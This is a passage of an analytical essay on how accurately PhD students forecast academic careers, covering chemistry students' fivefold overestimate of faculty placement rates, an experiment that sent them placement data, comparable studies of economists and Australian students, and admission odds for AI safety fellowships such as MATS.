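The 5% comes from matching names. Ganguli and colleagues listed everyone who finished a chemistry dissertation between 2008 and 2010 and looked for them in a 2015 directory of faculty at research-intensive universities. This misses anyone hired after 2015. It also misses chemists who became professors in departments outside the directory, which covers chemistry, chemical engineering and biochemistry programmes. (It misses professors in other countries too, but the survey asked only about the United States.)

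A count of job openings gives a similar result. In 2016, about 2,700 people earned chemistry PhDs, and research-intensive universities advertised 152 tenure-track posts in chemistry, or 5.6 for every 100 graduates.

Students at leading departments probably get more than their share of these posts, but this can only help so much. With 9,141 students and a six-year PhD, the surveyed departments produce roughly 1,500 graduates a year. If those graduates won all 152 posts, their placement rate would be about 10%. No single programme in the historical data had a rate above 10%. For the students' average forecast to be right, their departments' graduates would need about 365 posts a year, so departments that the chemistry listing doesn't cover would have to hire more than 200 of them.

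The 5% is a share of all graduates, including those who never applied for a faculty job. It is still the right comparison for the peer question, which asked about all graduates of the programme. It is also the right comparison for respondents' average estimate of their own chances, as long as they are typical of their classmates.

The respondents may not be representative, since 85% of the students didn't answer, and future professors might be especially willing to fill in a survey about careers in science. But the difference in response rates would have to be large to explain the results fully. At a 5% rate, about 457 of the 9,141 students would become professors. For 320 of them to be among the respondents, 70% of the future professors would have had to answer the survey, compared with about 12% of everyone else.

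The wording of the survey is a more serious worry. The questions specified research-intensive universities, but the labels beside the sliders mentioned only "a tenure-track position in the US". A student who skimmed the question may have counted teaching colleges as well. In Golde and Dore's older figures, 17% of chemistry PhDs held a tenure-track post of any kind after five years. The students' estimate for their peers, 24.5%, is about 1.4 times that figure. It's impossible to say how many students read the question this way, but their answers may account for some of the fivefold gap.

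### An error about the market

The two averages were almost equal, so the students didn't think they were better than their classmates. If they had known the true placement rate and held the same opinion of themselves, they would have put their own chances at about 5%. Their overestimate therefore seems to come from being too optimistic about the job market.

The argument still holds when some students don't want the job. Suppose half of a programme's students don't want a faculty post and put their own chance at zero, while the other half put theirs at 48%. The second group's estimate is twice the programme's believed rate of 24%, but it would be right if that rate were correct, because they would get all the posts.

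Equal averages can hide errors that cancel out, however. Some students may overrate themselves while others underrate themselves by as much. Among students with the same peer belief, men put their own chances higher than women did. Own-chance beliefs were also more spread out than peer beliefs, with a standard deviation of about 25 points compared with 18. (One appendix table gives these two figures with the labels apparently swapped.)

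It is also unclear whether students' beliefs about the job market shape their expectations for themselves or the reverse. A student who has never seen a placement record may start from her own hopes, assume she is fairly typical, and give her classmates the same chance. Her estimate of the market would then come from her confidence in herself, and correcting it might not change her opinion of her own prospects.

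Law students make the opposite mistake. *Optimistic Overconfidence* covers 629 students who entered the University of Illinois law school between 2014 and 2019 and predicted how their first-year grades would rank. The average prediction was the 75th percentile, and almost 95% of students expected to be at or above the middle. The average rank in a class has to be about the 50th percentile, so the state of the market can't explain the error. Students' actual grades correlated with their admission test scores (0.41) but hardly at all with their predictions (0.06). The paper also cites earlier research in which 52% of law students were very confident of finding a legal job, but only 16% were as confident about most of their classmates.

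Camerer and Lovallo's players resembled the law students, since many entered while expecting the average entrant to lose. This evidence suggests that placement figures would be more useful to the chemists, because they seem to be wrong about placement rates themselves.

### The papers they hoped to publish

When the study came out, it was too early to see which students would become professors, but their forecasts about publishing could be checked sooner. Ganguli and colleagues had asked them to estimate the chance of publishing a first-author paper in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*, the most prestigious science journals, before finishing the PhD.

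Only about one chemistry student in 200 does this, so the 1,301 students who answered could expect six or seven such papers between them. Their forecasts added up to 310, according to Ganguli and colleagues. (The average forecast they report, 24.9%, would give 324.)

Four years later, fewer than 1% of respondents had published one, according to UMass Amherst, Ganguli's university. Two-thirds of respondents had put their chance above 10%. Of those who had put it at 50% or more, 4.6% succeeded, so their forecasts were at least ten times too high.

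The confident students did do better than average, though, with a success rate of 4.6%, more than four times the rate for everyone. The students' forecasts therefore gave some information about who was likely to publish in *Nature*, even though the percentages themselves were unreliable.

Ganguli and colleagues also asked students about a more ordinary kind of success, publishing in a set of 11 highly regarded chemistry journals. Nearly half said they were certain to do so, and about 45% of those students did. These forecasts were too optimistic, but much less so than the ones about *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*.

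Some forecasts may be inflated because rare events are hard to place on a slider. A student who thinks something is unlikely may set the slider at 10% or 15%, because 0.5% is practically indistinguishable from zero on a scale marked in tens. This can't explain the forecasts of 50% or more.

Some students had been studying for less than six years when the researchers checked. Those in their first year in 2017 would have been starting their fifth in 2021, with time left to publish. Even if the number of successes doubled by graduation, fewer than 2% of students would have succeeded, compared with an average forecast of about 25%.

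These results are more reliable than those about faculty jobs, since they compare the forecasts and outcomes of the same people. But they don't show whether the students misjudged themselves or how hard it is to publish in the journals. Ganguli and colleagues didn't ask how many classmates would publish in *Nature*, so a student who thought a quarter of all chemists published there would look the same in the data as one who thought she was exceptional.

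### Who was most optimistic

The table shows how many percentage points each characteristic added to the average forecast when the others stayed the same. Ganguli and colleagues compared each year group with students in their fourth year or later.

| | Own chance of a faculty post | Share of peers who get one | Own chance of a *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | +9.8 | +7.4 | +17.8 |
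| Second-year student | +6.7 | +4.6 | +9.5 |
| Third-year student | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Foreign student | +8.3 | +3.8 | +9.4 |
| Student at a top-10 department | −2.6 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| Woman | −1.2 | +2.4 | +0.4 |

The figures for third-year students, top-10 departments, and women are statistically indistinguishable from zero, except that women were slightly more optimistic than men about their peers.

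First-year students were the most optimistic on all three questions, and most of the difference had gone by the third year. This is consistent with students learning about the job market during the PhD. But based on the averages, an American man in his fourth year or later, outside the top 10 departments, would still put his own chance at about 19% and his classmates' at about 20%, both roughly four times the historical rate. A foreign man in his first year would put his own chance at about 37%.

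Foreign students' confidence may be partly justified, because American programmes select them more strictly and they may be more able on average. But they also rate their classmates' chances more highly, which accounts for 3.8 points of the 8.3-point gap. Their own ability can't justify that, and they seem to know less about the American job market. The remaining 4.5 points might reflect ability, a stronger wish for an academic career, or overconfidence.

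More surprisingly, students at the top 10 departments weren't more hopeful than the others. You might expect someone with a famous supervisor to rate her chances highly. Perhaps these students see more of the competition, since they meet postdocs with excellent records who are still looking for jobs. Nobody asked them about this.

Together, these characteristics explain only about 4% to 7% of the variation in the forecasts, so they do little to predict an individual student's forecast. A department that gave placement figures only to its foreign and first-year students would miss many others who needed them.

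### From optimism to a postdoc

On average, the students put their chance of doing a postdoc at 54%. Ganguli and colleagues later looked up 455 respondents who had expected to graduate by 2020 and found that 34% had started one. The students overestimated their chances even though postdoc positions are easy to get, which makes doing one largely their own choice. Many may have lost interest in academia, as half of the initially interested chemists did in Roach and Sauermann's survey.

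This helps to explain the forecasts about faculty jobs, which almost always require a postdoc. If students think they have a 54% chance of doing a postdoc and a 24% chance of getting a faculty post, they are in effect assuming that a postdoc has a 44% chance of leading to a faculty post. In fact, 34% do a postdoc and 5% get a faculty post, which makes the chance about 15%. Students therefore overestimate their chance of doing a postdoc by a factor of 1.6 and the chance that a postdoc leads to a faculty post by a factor of 3, and together these produce the fivefold error. Placement records can correct the second error but not the first, because students are partly wrong about what they will want in five years.

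Students whose peer belief was 10 points higher put their own chance of doing a postdoc only about 2 points higher, on average. Even if the belief caused the plan, lowering the average peer belief from 24.5% to 5% would reduce the expected chance of a postdoc by only about 4 points, from 54% to 50%. The difference associated with being a foreign student was three times as large (12 points).

Ganguli and colleagues also asked students to imagine that they had just graduated and held three job offers:

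- a research job at a company for $90,000
- a postdoc at a top university for $50,000
- an assistant professorship at a leading liberal arts college for $70,000

On average, students gave themselves a 26% chance of choosing the postdoc, less than half the chance they gave themselves of doing one in real life. Some would presumably prefer to teach. Others may expect to do a postdoc because they doubt that anyone will offer them $90,000. For these students, the alternative (A) in the entry rule has a low value, and learning the placement rate of professors wouldn't raise it.

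### Why the earlier survey found accurate answers

Respondents to Sauermann and Roach's 2013 survey estimated the share of life scientists on the tenure track almost exactly, while the chemists surveyed in 2017 were off by a factor of five. The two surveys differed in almost every respect.

| | Sauermann and Roach | Ganguli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Life-science postdocs | Chemistry doctoral students |
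| Job | Any tenure-track post | Tenure-track post at a research-intensive US university |
| Deadline | Five years after the PhD | None |
| Average estimate | 14.75% | 24.5% |
| Official or historical share | 14.3%, later 10.6% | About 5% |

The chemists were asked about a rarer kind of post than the life scientists were, so they should have given a lower number, but they gave a higher one. The lack of a deadline in the chemists' question explains some of the difference, since more people reach a post eventually than within five years. If some of the chemists also counted teaching colleges, that would explain more of it, but not all.

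The difference in field can't be the whole explanation. Sauermann and Roach also asked postdocs who wanted a faculty post about their own chances and found no overconfidence among the chemists. So two surveys of the same field, four years apart, seem to conflict.

Postdocs do have better chances than first-year students, which explains much of the disagreement. Of every 100 chemistry graduates, about 34 do a postdoc. Outside the life sciences, 51% of postdocs told Sauermann and Roach that they had started mainly to get a tenure-track job. At that rate, about 17 of the 34 chemistry postdocs would be aspiring professors. If these 17 won all five of the research-intensive posts that go to 100 graduates, their chance would be 29%. A chemistry postdoc who wants a faculty job could therefore be right to put her chance at 24%, but an average estimate of 24% from a class of first-year students must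 be too high.

This explains why postdocs made accurate forecasts about themselves, but not why they also knew more about the market as a whole, since both surveys asked about the share of all PhDs. Experience is the most likely reason. The chemists' estimates for their peers were about seven points lower in the fourth year than in the first. The students Roach and Sauermann surveyed twice lowered their estimates of the odds by about 15 points in three years. Postdocs have had even more time to learn, and have watched friends apply for jobs.

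The kind of mistake also seems to change with experience. The chemistry students misjudged the market but didn't rate themselves above their classmates, whereas the life-science postdocs judged the market well but were overconfident about their own chances. This could be because students with a low opinion of their abilities drop out along the way, but nobody has asked the same people the same questions from the first year of the PhD to the end of the postdoc.

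### Economists and their careers

*Career expectations and outcomes* (Helppie-McFall, Parolin and Zafar, 2025) compares economists' forecasts with their careers over a longer period. It uses a survey that asked economics PhD candidates who looked for jobs between 2008 and 2010 about their long-term prospects, including whether they expected to get tenure and publish regularly. The researchers matched the answers to public records of the candidates' jobs and publications through 2022, at least 12 years after the job search.

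Women were about 10 percentage points less likely than men to expect tenure or regular publication. The 2024 working-paper version, *Career Expectations and Outcomes*, reports a very similar gap between what men and women later achieved. Expectations also predicted outcomes about equally well for both sexes, and for people in and out of relationships. So these women don't seem to have been too pessimistic about their careers, or at least no more so than the men.

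Chen, Kim and Liu (2017), in *Do Female Professors Survive the 19th-century Tenure System?*, found a similar difference in careers. In the economics PhD class of 2008, women were 9.6% less likely than men to have received tenure and promotion within eight years.

Although the two gaps are about the same size, differences in expectations explain only about 19% of the gap in tenure and 13% of the gap in publications. To see how this is possible, suppose 70% of men and 60% of women expect tenure, and people who expect it are 19 points more likely to get it than people who don't. The 10-point difference in expectations then accounts for 1.9 points of a 10-point difference in tenure, or 19%. The rest comes from differences between men and women who had the same expectations.

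Even the 19% may not be an effect of low expectations. A woman who has seen how her department treats its female staff may expect not to get tenure because she has correctly identified an obstacle, and persuading her to be more hopeful wouldn't remove it.

Forecasts can also predict outcomes even when they are inaccurate on average, as the chemists' hopes for papers in *Nature* were. If every economist had been 20 points too optimistic, their expectations would have predicted who got tenure just as well, and the gap between men and women would have been the same.

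The economists also had advantages as forecasters. They were finishing the PhD and already looking for jobs, so they knew much more about their own records than a first-year chemist does. Students who had given up on the job market weren't in the survey. The job market was probably better for economists too, judging by recent figures. In a University of Arkansas survey of departments, 91% of the men and 88% of the women who looked for jobs for 2025–26 found one, though not necessarily in a university. The economists' forecasts therefore don't show that chemists' forecasts will improve by themselves in time to affect their decision to take a postdoc.

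### An Australian university

At one Australian university, PhD students' career hopes look surprisingly close to graduates' outcomes. In *Aspiration versus outcome*, Lane, Dooley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 445 current PhD students and 175 graduates from the previous five years. Among the students, 49% were aiming for an academic job, and 68% of those were confident of getting one; 59% of the graduates had one.

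The second figure is probably too high. Only 14% of graduates answered, and those who worked at universities may have been more willing to take part in university research. Of the graduates who answered, 65% remembered aiming for an academic job, far more than the 49% of current students. Lane and colleagues therefore also used national estimates, in which between 39% and 52% of Australian PhD holders work in higher education. Since 55% of the students wanted some kind of university job, a few of them seem likely to be disappointed, but far fewer than the four in five implied by the chemistry survey.

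Different definitions of success explain much of this. The American chemists had to forecast whether they would get a tenure-track post at a research-intensive university. The Australian figures count anyone who works in higher education, including administrators. The survey of graduates counted the job in which a person worked the most hours, so a lecturer on a casual contract counted as just as successful as a professor with a permanent one. One graduate thought it "verges on dishonest" for universities not to tell new students how few secure academic posts there are.

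Students' confidence at this university was not clearly related to how far they were into their PhD, whereas the American chemists became less optimistic after the first two years. The Australians' confidence was more closely related to how they rated their career skills and how satisfied they were with the PhD, though even these links were weak. A student may feel confident because her supervisor is helpful and her thesis is on schedule, but neither affects how many jobs are available.

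Other groups of students in Australia were much less hopeful. Lane and colleagues cite a survey of 50 geography students in which 76% were most interested in academic work, but only 36% of those felt positive about their prospects. In a survey of 109 politics and international relations students, 46% wanted an academic career, and only 16% of all respondents were confident of succeeding in their chosen career. These students kept going even though most didn't expect to get what they wanted, so over-optimism can't be the reason.

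## 2017 to 2026: What happened when students were shown placement rates

Chemistry students who overestimated their classmates' chances could rarely have looked up the true figure. Ganguli and colleagues checked departments' websites in 2017 and found that 70% of the departments gave no placement information. Most of the others named a few employers that had hired their graduates, or gave totals for broad types of industry. The researchers then gave some students the true figure in an experiment.

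### What departments publish

Universities publish more data on their PhD graduates' careers than they used to, especially in biomedicine. Members of the group Rescuing Biomedical Research recalled in University Affairs that in 2015 only about two dozen American universities collected and published such data. According to *Visualization of gender, race, citizenship and academic performance* (2018), most doctoral programmes had not been collecting it. *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto* (2019) reported that nine US research institutes had formed a coalition in response to calls for better data.

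*Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting* (Collins, Layton and colleagues, 2025) describes publishing these outcomes as "becoming standard practice". Some funders also push for it, including the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which asks for outcome data from universities seeking its training grants. The 70% figure from 2017 is therefore probably out of date for universities as a whole, though it's less clear how much chemistry departments have changed.

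Published figures can still mislead. Collins and colleagues compared 13 systems for classifying careers and found that no two had fully equivalent categories. Suppose a department reports that 60% of its recent graduates work in academia, but five in six of those are postdocs. A first-year student could easily take 60% as her chance of becoming a professor. Universities also use career outcomes to attract applicants, so departments with good records have the most to gain from publishing theirs, and the rates students find may be better than average.

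British students have had to rely on old figures. Times Higher Education's *Where do UK PhD graduates go?* traces the much-quoted claim that 0.45% of PhD students become professors to a 2010 Royal Society report, which used estimates based on 2005 data. The claim is easy to misread because many permanent academics in Britain aren't called professors. The Careers Research and Advisory Centre wants a central service to combine tax records, LinkedIn profiles and other sources.

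Outsiders can also compile placement rates. *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords* (Jennings, 2026) covers people who graduated between 2014 and 2024 from mainly English-language philosophy PhD programmes around the world. Permanent academic placement looks steady since the previous update in 2024.

### An email with a link

For their experiment, Ganguli and colleagues built a website with a table of each chemistry department's historical placement rate, as of 2015. The experiment had five steps:

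1. The researchers put departments of similar rank into groups of three.
2. In each group, they randomly chose one department to get the link and one to be a control. In the remaining department, they randomised student by student.
3. In autumn 2017, survey respondents in the link departments got a thank-you email that pointed to the website. Those in the control departments got no email.
4. About a year later, the researchers repeated several of the questions, including those about beliefs.
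5. In 2019 and 2021, they searched online for the jobs of respondents who had expected to graduate by 2020.

Students talk to each other, so it made sense to give everyone in a department the same treatment. If only half of a laboratory got the link, the other half might hear about it and no longer be a fair control group. But classmates also share advisers and rumours, so the main comparison, which rests on about 18 pairs of departments, is less informative than one would expect from the number of students.

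Together, the link and control departments had 806 respondents. Ganguli and colleagues report 347 follow-up responses for this comparison, but their estimates of changes in belief use 316. Across all the departments, 500 students completed both surveys, or 5.5% of the 9,141 originally invited, so they may not be typical chemistry students. But the link didn't clearly affect who answered the follow-up, so dropouts probably didn't bias the comparison much.

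The trial's public registration, *Preferences, Information, and Entry into Academic Careers* (Ganguli, Gaule and Vuletic, 2018), lists career preferences and actual career choices as the main outcomes, and beliefs as secondary ones. The researchers filed it in August 2018, after sending the links but before the follow-up survey, so they couldn't have chosen the main outcomes to suit the follow-up answers.

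### Beliefs a year later

The table shows the effect of the link, adjusted for students' initial beliefs, gender, nationality, year of study and department rank. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data), calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of the link | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own chance of a faculty post | −3.8 points | −7.5 to just below 0 |
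| Share of peers who get one | −0.9 points | −3.8 to 2.1 |
| Attractiveness of a faculty post (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.29 | 0.07 to 0.51 |
| Started a postdoc | +2.5 points | −6.7 to 11.7 |

Students who got the link lowered their estimates of their own chances by 3.8 points more than the control group did, but the evidence is fairly thin. Before adjustment, the difference was 6.0 points, and part of that seems to have come from link students starting out more hopeful. People who give a very high answer once tend to give a lower one the next time, regardless of what they read in between. In their 2020 working paper, Ganguli and colleagues also pooled these students with those who got the link in departments where they randomised students individually. The effect was then 2.8 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

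The link hardly changed students' estimates of their peers' chances, which is stranger because the table on the website was about peers. Both groups lowered these estimates by about four points over the year, so they probably ended at around 20% or 21%. If 35% of the link students had read the table, believed it and put their peers' chances at 5%, the average in the link departments would have ended more than five points below the control group's, a gap outside the confidence interval. Many students who read the table must have forgotten the figures, disbelieved them or decided that they didn't apply to their own classmates. A student could reasonably add a few points for people hired after 2015, but not the fifteen or so needed to get from 5% to these estimates.

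Ganguli and colleagues call this puzzling because they had expected students' beliefs about their peers' chances to change at least as much as beliefs about their own. Perhaps a student's forecast about herself partly reflects what she plans to do. Discouraging numbers could remind her of her doubts about academia, even if she doesn't remember them.

The most optimistic students seem to have changed their minds most. In the fifth of students with the highest initial estimates, the link lowered beliefs about both their own chances and their peers' by about 11 points. But each fifth has only about 63 people, split between departments that received the link and control departments, and the difference between the most and least optimistic fifths is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

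A faculty post became less attractive to students in both groups over the year, but the link reduced the decline. Before adjustment, the post's rating fell by about 0.4 points in the control departments and 0.2 in the link departments. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that learning how hard the job is to get may have made it seem more desirable. In the entry rule, the link would then lower the believed chance (p) but raise the value of the prize (F). If p falls from 24% to 20.2% in the earlier example, the value of entering falls from 116.4 to 112.2, and raising F from 200 to about 221 would offset the loss.

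### The students who opened the link

Many students never saw the table. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that at least 35% of those who got the link visited the website, compared with about 1% of the control group. If the link affected only students who visited the website, and 35% of the follow-up respondents had done so, those students lowered their estimates of their own chances by about 11 points (3.8 ÷ 0.35).

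The real fall among students who opened the site was probably smaller, because 35% is the minimum share who did. If half did, the fall was 7.5 points. People who answer a second survey may also be more likely to open a link in an email. And if readers told their classmates about the figures, part of the average fall came from students who never visited the site. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 21 points even if exactly 35% of students opened the site.

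An 11-point fall would lower a typical reader's estimate from 24% to 13%, which is still more than twice the historical rate. It is also above 9.1%, the chance below which the person in the entry-rule example would choose the alternative. Entering would still be worth 104.3 to her, compared with 100 for the alternative. A student could therefore lower her estimate a lot because of the website and still sensibly make the same decision.

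### What the postdoc result can rule out

About a third of the 455 students whose jobs the researchers looked up had started a postdoc. Students who got the link were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have started one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. UMass Amherst described the two groups as equally likely to do a postdoc, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a drop of almost 7 points.

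If each percentage-point drop in a student's estimate of her own chances also lowered her chance of doing a postdoc by one point, the link would have reduced the share of students doing postdocs by 3.8 points. An experiment with the same design would need about 5,500 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

In the first survey, the link between peer beliefs and postdoc plans was much weaker, with plans differing by about 2 points for every 10-point difference in beliefs. If students' beliefs about their own chances work the same way, the expected fall is less than one point. To detect it, the experiment would need more than 100,000 students, far more than the number of chemistry PhD students in the United States.

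Even a very persuasive website might have had no detectable effect. By the earlier estimate, about 17 in every 100 chemistry graduates do a postdoc mainly to get a tenure-track job. If 35% of those 17 opened the site and all of them decided against a postdoc, the share starting one would fall by 6 points, which is still just inside the confidence interval.

The experiment makes it unlikely that sending students a link reduces the number of postdocs by much more than a fifth, but it doesn't rule out that placement rates affect careers.

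The career search also missed many of the first-years, who had the most to learn. They would normally graduate in about 2023, and the researchers looked up only people who expected to finish by 2020. In the 2020 working paper, which followed those who expected to finish by 2019, only 5% had been in their first two years. (The 2021 version lists 20% of its career sample as first-years, which is hard to square with a six-year PhD.)

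### Why careers might not change

Ganguli and colleagues offer several explanations for why the true effect on postdocs might be close to zero. They say they can't distinguish between them, but some fit the evidence better than others.

The message may have been too weak. It was one link in a thank-you email, and a year later students in departments that were sent the link probably still overestimated their classmates' chances by a factor of about four. In the published article, as quoted by UMass Amherst, the researchers suggest that personal testimonials might work better than abstract numbers. The working paper suggests that students would trust the figures more if they came from their own department or the American Chemical Society.

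Students may also want to do research so much that the odds hardly matter. In NEPM's 2022 interview *'Overly optimistic'*, Ganguli said that some people are drawn to the puzzles, and "even in the face of data, maybe it doesn't matter". This fits the entry rule, in which someone who values a professorship at 300 instead of 200 goes ahead even at 5% odds. But this can't be true of every chemist, since two-thirds of those the researchers looked up hadn't started a postdoc.

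The years already spent in training are a weaker explanation. A student finishing a PhD has spent them whether she goes to a company or takes a postdoc, and she has to apply for a new job either way. Those years can explain why students who learn the odds don't quit the PhD, but not why they would choose a postdoc afterwards. They might matter more to someone whose skills and contacts are useful only in universities.

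Visa rules probably lead some foreign students to take a postdoc whatever their chance of a professorship. But only 28% of the students in the career search were foreign. If none of them responded to the link and the Americans' postdoc rate fell by 10 points, the overall rate would still fall by about 7 points. Visa rules could therefore hide only about a quarter of an effect.

A postdoc might also help a student's career outside academia, in which case the faculty placement rate isn't very relevant. Ganguli told NEPM that a postdoc can help a chemist get a job in industry. Kahn and Ginther's earnings figures are evidence against such a benefit in biomedicine, but many students believe that companies want postdoctoral experience, and that belief could be reason enough to do a postdoc. The website couldn't correct the belief, because it covered only faculty jobs.

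### Profiles of working chemists

Ganguli and colleagues also tried telling students about other careers, which many postdocs had said they knew little about. In the departments where they randomised individual students, some respondents got a link to "Chemists in the Real World", an American Chemical Society page with photographs and profiles of chemists, most of whom work outside universities. The 2020 working paper reports the results, but the 2021 version leaves them out and calls this part a pilot.

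The table compares the two links using the working paper's estimates. For the placement rates, it uses only the departments where every respondent got the link.

| Outcome | Link to placement rates | Link to profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Own chance of a faculty post | −3.1 points | −6.0 points |
| Chance of choosing a postdoc from three imaginary job offers | −0.7 points | −4.3 points |
| Attractiveness of government research (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.03 | +0.27 |
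| Started a postdoc by 2019 | +2.9 points | −2.6 points |

The placement rates had a statistically significant effect only on students' beliefs about their own chances, while the profiles had significant effects on every outcome but the last. The profiles therefore look more effective, even at lowering students' hopes of a faculty post, although they were meant to show careers rather than odds. A student who becomes interested in a government laboratory may lower her estimate of her chance of becoming a professor simply because she is less likely to try.

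These results need more caution than those for the placement rates. Only about 60 students who got the link to the profiles answered the follow-up survey, and the researchers couldn't track how many had opened the page. Students who got the link were also about 9 percentage points less likely to answer than the control group. If those who didn't answer had found the profiles irrelevant, the results would overstate how persuasive the page was.

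The estimated effects also depend on the comparison group. The table compares students who got the profiles with students in other departments, where nobody got an email. Some of their classmates got no email either, but they also lowered their estimates of their own chances, by 2.7 points relative to the control departments, and their preference for a postdoc by 2.6 points. Compared with these classmates, students who got the profiles lowered their estimates by only 3.3 points and their preference for a postdoc by 1.7. With so few students, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Students may also have shared the profiles with classmates, which would make the effect look too small in this second comparison.

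The profiles had no detectable effect on actual careers either. The confidence interval for the effect on starting a postdoc runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 5. Only 18% of the students whom the researchers looked up had started one by 2019. The profiles might well be the better way to influence students' careers, but a much larger trial would be needed to find out.

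### People who have not yet enrolled

Everyone in the experiment had already started a PhD. Ganguli and colleagues suggest future research on how prospective students respond to career information. Prospective students have more reason to act on placement rates than fifth-year students do, because they can still decide not to start a PhD.

She can also respond by choosing a different PhD programme. According to Collins and colleagues, prospective students consider career outcomes when choosing a programme. Suppose one department places 2% of its graduates in faculty posts and another places 8%. If both publish their rates, applicants may move from the first to the second, and the total number of PhD students may not change. If the number of faculty posts also stays the same, so does the average student's chance of getting one.

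Total enrolment is also an uncertain guide to how people respond to the odds, because it depends on how long students take to finish as well as how many start. HEPI (2026) counts 110,455 students in doctoral research degrees in the UK in 2024/25, over 10,000 more than in 2016. The rise may mean that the poor job market isn't deterring people, but longer degrees could also produce a rise of about that size. If 25,000 people start each year, 100,000 are enrolled when they stay for four years and 110,000 when they stay for 4.4 years.

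A change in the number of doctoral applications after the US funding cuts of 2025 would not settle whether worse odds put people off. One person can apply to several programmes, and someone who expects fewer offers has a reason to apply to more of them. If 10,000 people send six applications each, universities receive 60,000. If 1,000 of those people give up and the rest send seven each, the total rises to 63,000, even though the number of applicants has fallen by a tenth.

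Timing and the number of places also make the figures harder to interpret. Many American programmes close applications around December for entry the following autumn, so many applicants for 2025 entry applied before the cuts. Departments that lose grants may admit fewer students, which would reduce enrolment even if just as many people wanted to come.

Applicants may also be reacting to something other than the odds of a faculty post. Visa rules may keep foreign applicants away, while a bad job market for new graduates can make a funded PhD more attractive (A). A better test would count people instead of applications, separate foreign applicants from Americans, and ask both groups before and after the news how likely they thought they were to get a faculty post.

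## 2022 to 2026: The odds AI safety applicants face and what they are told

People who want to enter AI safety research can usually look up their odds, which few chemistry students could do before starting a PhD. Researchers in this field run experiments on existing AI systems, work on theory, or study law and policy. Many enter through an AI safety fellowship, a mentored and usually funded programme that lasts weeks or months. AI companies offer fellowships too. OpenAI announced a pilot for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

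MATS, one of the largest programmes, is a non-profit whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021. For summer 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend alone works out to $65,000 a year, more than the $50,000 postdoc salary in the chemists' imaginary job offers.

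### Admission to MATS since 2022

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it admitted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. For summer 2026 it had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%.

It's hard to tell whether the odds improved between 2025 and 2026. The 5.7% could be a rise from 4.3% or a fall from 7%, and neither comparison is quite fair because MATS changed its process. In 2026 it reviewed applications centrally for the first time and cut most people before they could apply to individual mentors. The number of applicants did grow. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026 (including seven duplicates), compared with 1,296 for the previous cohort and 878 two cohorts before that.

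The 2026 offer figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned online analysis of selection data. They fit the numbers on MATS's main website. *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS says in its advice to applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them.

The tables in the analysis seem more reliable than the commentary. For example, according to the commentary, the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but in the table it falls from 44% to 35%.

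### How MATS chose its 2026 fellows

The summer 2026 selection had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and picked one or more research tracks, such as theory or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. Language models scored the remaining applications. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%.
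3. Those who advanced applied to "streams", each led by one or more mentors. Mentors could set work tests or hold interviews, and then ranked the people they wanted.

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 40% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
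| Offered a place | 126 | 67% |

The remaining 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list.

An applicant's odds therefore rise as they advance, from 5.7% at the start to 16% for someone who reaches the mentors' stage and 24% for someone invited to a test or interview. Someone who still quotes the 5.7% after an interview invitation is too pessimistic, much like a chemistry postdoc who uses the placement rate for all graduates.

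The scoring favoured people who already worked close to the field. Research skills from a distant subject counted for 60% of their usual value. If chemistry counted as distant, a chemist with the same mark for everything would score a fifth less than an AI researcher with those marks.

The selection process may also be poor at identifying the best researchers. For three earlier cohorts, MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

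However, mentors rated only the people who got in. A test can be good at weeding out weak programmers and still be a poor guide to differences among those who pass. The evidence on young musicians' competition awards had the same problem. Still, a narrow rejection is only weak evidence that an applicant would have done badly.

### Why an admission rate is not a placement rate

MATS's 5.7% acceptance rate is for a temporary programme, so it doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting a job in the field. Applicants can still have a career in the field after being rejected, and a place in the programme doesn't guarantee a job afterwards.

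People also apply to several programmes. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, puts its own acceptance rate at around 3% and that of similar programmes at 1–5%. Suppose someone has a 3.5% chance of getting into each of ten programmes. The chance that all ten turn her down is 0.965¹⁰, or 70%, so she has a 30% chance of at least one offer.

That assumes the ten decisions are independent, but programmes probably want many of the same people. If they agreed completely, anyone rejected by one would be rejected by all ten, and her chance would still be 3.5%.

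The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose one applicant in ten is strong and has a 26% chance at each programme, while everyone else has a 1% chance. The average chance per application is still 3.5%. After ten applications, 95% of the strong applicants have at least one offer, compared with just under 10% of the others and 18% of applicants overall. Both groups see the same published rate, so to estimate her own odds an applicant also has to know which group she is in.

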